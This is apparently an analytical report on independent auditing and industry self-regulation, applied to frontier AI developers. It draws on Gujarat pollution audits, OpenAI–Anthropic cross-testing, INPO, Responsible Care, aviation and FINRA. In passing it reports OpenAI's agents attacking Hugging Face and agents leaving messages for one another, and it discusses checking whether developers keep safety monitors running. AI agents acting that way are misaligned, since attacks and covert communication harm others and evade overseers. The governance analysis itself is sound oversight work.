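The best evidence that it matters how auditors are hired comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different way of hiring auditors in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

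The economists chose 233 of 473 plants at random to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers then repeated the measurements at some of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many plants as just below the legal limit when they were above it. They reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the plants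 that had polluted most.

This evidence is unusually strong because plants came under the new rules at random and the study measured pollution as well as paperwork. The same auditing firms reported more truthfully at plants that did not choose and pay them, so false reports probably came from the firms' incentives rather than a shortage of honest auditors. But the economists changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

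The lesson about incentives should also apply to AI. An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill to get its next assignment has a reason to be lenient, whether the developer provides money or access. A common pool of funds could replace payments from developers, which METR already does without. Assigning evaluators at random would remove the reward for leniency, provided developers could not refuse the evaluator they were assigned.

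Repeating the measurements would be harder. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the reading with a legal limit, but evaluators have no agreed limit for subversion, and two competent teams could reach different conclusions from the same training run. A second team would also need access to the same confidential information. OpenAI has given both METR and Apollo access to its largest reinforcement learning run, which may make a partial check possible if its terms let them compare what they find.

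Random re-checks are also less likely to catch a dishonest evaluator when there are few companies to assess. If one audit in ten is re-checked at random, an auditor who falsifies 15 reports has a 79% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁵), but an evaluator that misreports on three AI developers has only a 27% chance. With so few companies, nearly every assessment would need a re-check. Gujarat also had plenty of trained auditors to assign, while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier training run.

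The plants had a reason to respond to honest reports because Gujarat's regulator could shut them down or cut off their electricity. METR and Apollo report to the public, so if customers, investors and governments ignored an unfavourable report, a developer could allow truthful evaluations without changing anything.

### Rivals as testers

Other frontier developers have the skills to check a company's claims, which most outsiders lack, and they have no wish to flatter a competitor. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. They published the results on 27 August.

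Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including the development of biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they rarely gave false answers but were less useful. OpenAI's own models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

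The companies were willing to publish unflattering results about themselves, and each learned something from tests it had not designed. But each tested models that anyone could already use, and neither examined the other's training, internal deployment or procedures, so the exercise could not have exposed a danger like the one OpenAI faced a year later.

A company testing a rival's model might exaggerate its faults to win customers. Or the two companies might go easy on each other, since each will soon receive the other's report. A company can also cut off a rival's access. In late July 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, although it said that access for safety testing would continue.

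The binding agreement the two companies were negotiating in autumn 2026 should make it harder for either to withdraw after a bad result, but only for tests of commercial models.

Rivals are also reluctant to show each other their best test questions, because a developer could train its model to pass them. Google DeepMind has worked on a secure computation method that lets an evaluator test a model while keeping the questions secret. In a post quoted by MINT Research, its staff write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Competitors could use something similar to test each other's unreleased models without sharing the models or the questions. They would still learn only how a model answered, not whether its developer had kept the monitor running.

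## Do industry bodies restrain their members?

If its members agreed, an industry body could send inspectors to see how a developer runs its own tests, which a rival testing a finished model cannot see. The Frontier Model Forum mainly shares information and the planned Standards Authority is still in preparation, so it is too early to judge whether industry bodies restrain AI developers. Nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and finance have had industry bodies for decades, with very different results.

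### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but damaged public trust in every nuclear plant in the country. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the industry then formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter had recommended.

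INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities to each plant roughly every two years. The team watches operators at work, reports its findings to the utility's chief executive in person, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. By about 2011, the inspections covered 104 reactors run by 26 utilities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

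The public does not see the ratings, but the chief executives see one another's at a yearly meeting. An executive with a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know that an accident there would hurt them too. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 history of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, Joseph Rees calls this "communitarian regulation" and considers it a surprising success.

The utilities also depend on each other financially. American law requires all reactor operators to contribute to a common fund if an accident costs more than the responsible plant's own insurance covers. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own jointly, requires access to INPO's reports as a condition of cover. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

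### Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, show how much this pressure can achieve. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a confidential letter to a member of the utility's board. John Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC and claimed in a covering note that it raised "no new substantive issues".

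INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive that managers were not holding staff to account. They returned earlier than usual in December 1985 and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and met him privately the following April. In October 1986 the rating improved slightly, to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

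The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. They told managers first, without success, and then went to the NRC. INPO had correctly identified weak management more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings had not led the utility to fix the problem.

INPO pressed harder once the plant had closed. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the utility's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but the improvements would probably not last because the approach to management had not changed. The executives continued to blame the plant's staff. In December they refused to show INPO the records of their internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts. Witnesses in those records described rubber-band fights, video games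 and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Pate's January letter held senior management responsible. INPO asked the utility to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin and the chief executive left their posts within months, and the NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

INPO had demanded deeper changes than it expected the regulator to require, which is evidence that an industry body can hold its members to more than the law requires. But it had much more influence after the NRC closed the plant. Until then, the executives could ignore a bad rating and keep selling electricity. Afterwards, they were losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to reopen.

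### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

American reactors became much more reliable between 1980 and 2000. The average reactor shut down automatically because something had gone wrong about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by 2000. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from 56% to 88% of their maximum. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's leaders credited self-regulation when they spoke to the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

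The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may have helped American nuclear plants improve after the Three Mile Island accident, but nobody can measure its share of the improvement. Every American nuclear utility joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and some poorly performing plants closed. From the 1990s, many utilities also earned more by keeping their reactors running.

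INPO's inspections have also missed serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry allows a better test because many companies stayed outside its safety programme. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

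The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a factory or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Lenox compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, 130 of which were members in 1990. They added up each plant's reported emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry.

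The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than their competitors, and they improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter test, which in effect relied on companies that joined or left during the period, membership made no significant difference. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down. Members could still truthfully point to falling pollution, because emissions across the industry fell by nearly half.

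Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion using more years of data. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, they followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joins, they used factors such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside it. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so an increase of this size would offset between three and four years of progress. Their estimate depends on the assumption that early membership in the trade association affected later pollution only through the programme.

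The same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. The main estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) is that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a much smaller benefit, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Companies may have responded differently to explosions and routine pollution because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms neighbours, who may not notice it. If AI developers behave similarly, an industry body will do more about failures that embarrass its members than about dangers mainly to other people.

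### What outside certification changed

Until 2000, Responsible Care had never expelled a member for breaking its codes. From 2005 the association required every member to pass an audit by an independent firm, which seemed to address the main criticism of the programme.

Third-party certification made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

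The auditors' task probably explains much of this. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) point out in an earlier draft that the auditors certified a company's management system by checking that the company set goals and reviewed its progress, but did not require it to meet any level of emissions. They also report that by 2002 government rules covered 75% of what Responsible Care had originally asked for, up from 13% in 1988, so certification may have had little to add.

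Certification has had better results elsewhere. Vidovic and her co-authors cite two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international environmental standard, cut pollution more than uncertified ones, even though that standard also concerns management systems. But the auditors that signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire could, like those in the chemical industry, approve a monitoring policy without checking that staff follow it.

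### Aviation's shared warnings

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. People can therefore report their own mistakes without handing evidence to the agency that could punish them.

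AI developers have no neutral body that collects reports of problems from all of them and passes on the lessons without naming anyone. A researcher who sees agents leaving messages for one another can tell a manager or, in some cases, a government office. Under OpenAI's own reporting scheme, the company decides what to publish.

Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s. The team aimed to reduce the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% within ten years. Its members identified the causes of past crashes and agreed on the changes most likely to prevent more. By 2008 the team reported a reduction of 83%.

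The team had a numerical target, so its results are easier to judge than those of Responsible Care, which promised continuous improvement. But the FAA required some of the important changes during the same period, including systems that warn pilots when they are flying towards the ground. Fatal crashes were also so rare that one or two could change the rate considerably. The team probably deserves part of the credit, but how much is uncertain.

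The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) attributes aviation's safety record partly to an understanding that companies do not compete on safety. Airlines can cooperate in this way because telling a rival about a confusing runway sign reveals nothing of commercial value. But an AI developer that reports a dangerous capability may also reveal how advanced its research is.

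### A financial regulator that looked in the wrong place

Finance is a test case for whether legal powers enable industry bodies to restrain their members. FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, has the compulsory membership and penalties that AI bodies lack, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, ran one of the largest frauds in history until he confessed in December 2008. FINRA and its predecessor had regularly examined his brokerage business, but the fraud was in the part of his firm that managed clients' money, which FINRA said was outside its authority. The SEC had authority over that part and received detailed warnings for years, but it also failed to uncover the fraud.

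Thomas argues that a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers more easily than an AI company could among perhaps a dozen developers. But inspectors had visited Madoff's firm, and they missed his fraud more because of what they examined and how they handled the warnings than because they were too busy. An AI body that could inspect only released models would have a similar blind spot, however few members it had.

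### How AI compares

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary bodies can play an important part in AI safety by using the companies' own expertise and resources. They address recommendations to national regulators as well as to industry, so they do not expect companies to ensure safety alone. However, they chose two industries where such bodies helped improve safety. Comparing these with the chemical industry makes it easier to see what the successful bodies had that others lacked.

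| Condition | Nuclear power | Responsible Care before 2005 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's accident hurts the others | Strong: shared reputation and a common accident fund | Moderate: shared reputation | Moderate: incidents bring scrutiny to every developer, but customers can switch to a rival |
| Few members | 26 utilities by about 2011 | 130 to 160 companies | Strong: a handful of leading developers |
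| Inspection | Strong: visits by staff from other utilities | Weak: companies assessed themselves | Weak to moderate: evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but no body inspects every developer |
| Real penalties | Moderate: exposure to fellow executives and the insurer | Weak: no expulsions | Weak: the joint pledges set no clear penalties |
| A regulator in reserve | Strong: the NRC can close a plant | Weak: no agency enforced the codes | Weak in the United States, stronger in the European Union |

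The last two conditions support each other. King and Lenox note that INPO had shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC only twice by the time they wrote, but every utility knew it could. When the Deepwater Horizon commission considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any new body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reports.

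A regulator is useful as a backstop only if it is willing to act. In *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, the American watchdog group POGO accuses the NRC of giving way to the nuclear industry. The title comes from an NRC official's complaint in 1987, the same year the NRC closed Peach Bottom, so an agency can be firm in one case and weak in others.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King also stresses that members need somewhere to discuss and revise the rules. AI developers already have this in the Frontier Model Forum's working groups, but they are much further from having the inspections and penalties needed to enforce revised rules.

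### What makes AI harder

Shared damage restrains companies only if they lose more from a rival's accident than they gain. Suppose an accident at one AI developer costs each rival $2 billion in new regulation and lost trust, but brings each $3 billion in business from that developer's former customers. Each rival is then $1 billion better off and has no commercial reason to police anyone else's safety. A nuclear utility in the 1980s could rarely win another's customers, because most utilities had a local monopoly. By contrast, investors bought heavily into Anthropic four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A disaster large enough to threaten the whole industry would give developers a stronger common interest, but they would have to act on it before the disaster happened.

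Utilities also had little to gain from being first. Safely run plants usually produced more electricity, so good practice often paid for itself. An AI developer has far more to gain from being first, so it is more tempted to break a shared rule just when the rule matters most.

INPO's two-year inspection cycle would also be too slow for AI, since six or seven major models could appear between visits. Inspectors would have to come far more often, or stay inside the company as METR does at Anthropic.

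An American industry body cannot compel foreign competitors to join, which makes all of this harder. Nuclear operators faced a similar problem after 1986, when the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union damaged the industry everywhere. In 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges for them to inspect one another's plants. They could allow these inspections without helping a competitor build a better reactor first.

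AI developers have more secrets to protect, but some inspections require access to very few of them. To check that a monitor ran during every high-risk test, an inspector needs a list of the tests and reliable logs, but doesn't need to see the model's design. Rival developers could agree to such inspections long before they were willing to share their research with one another.
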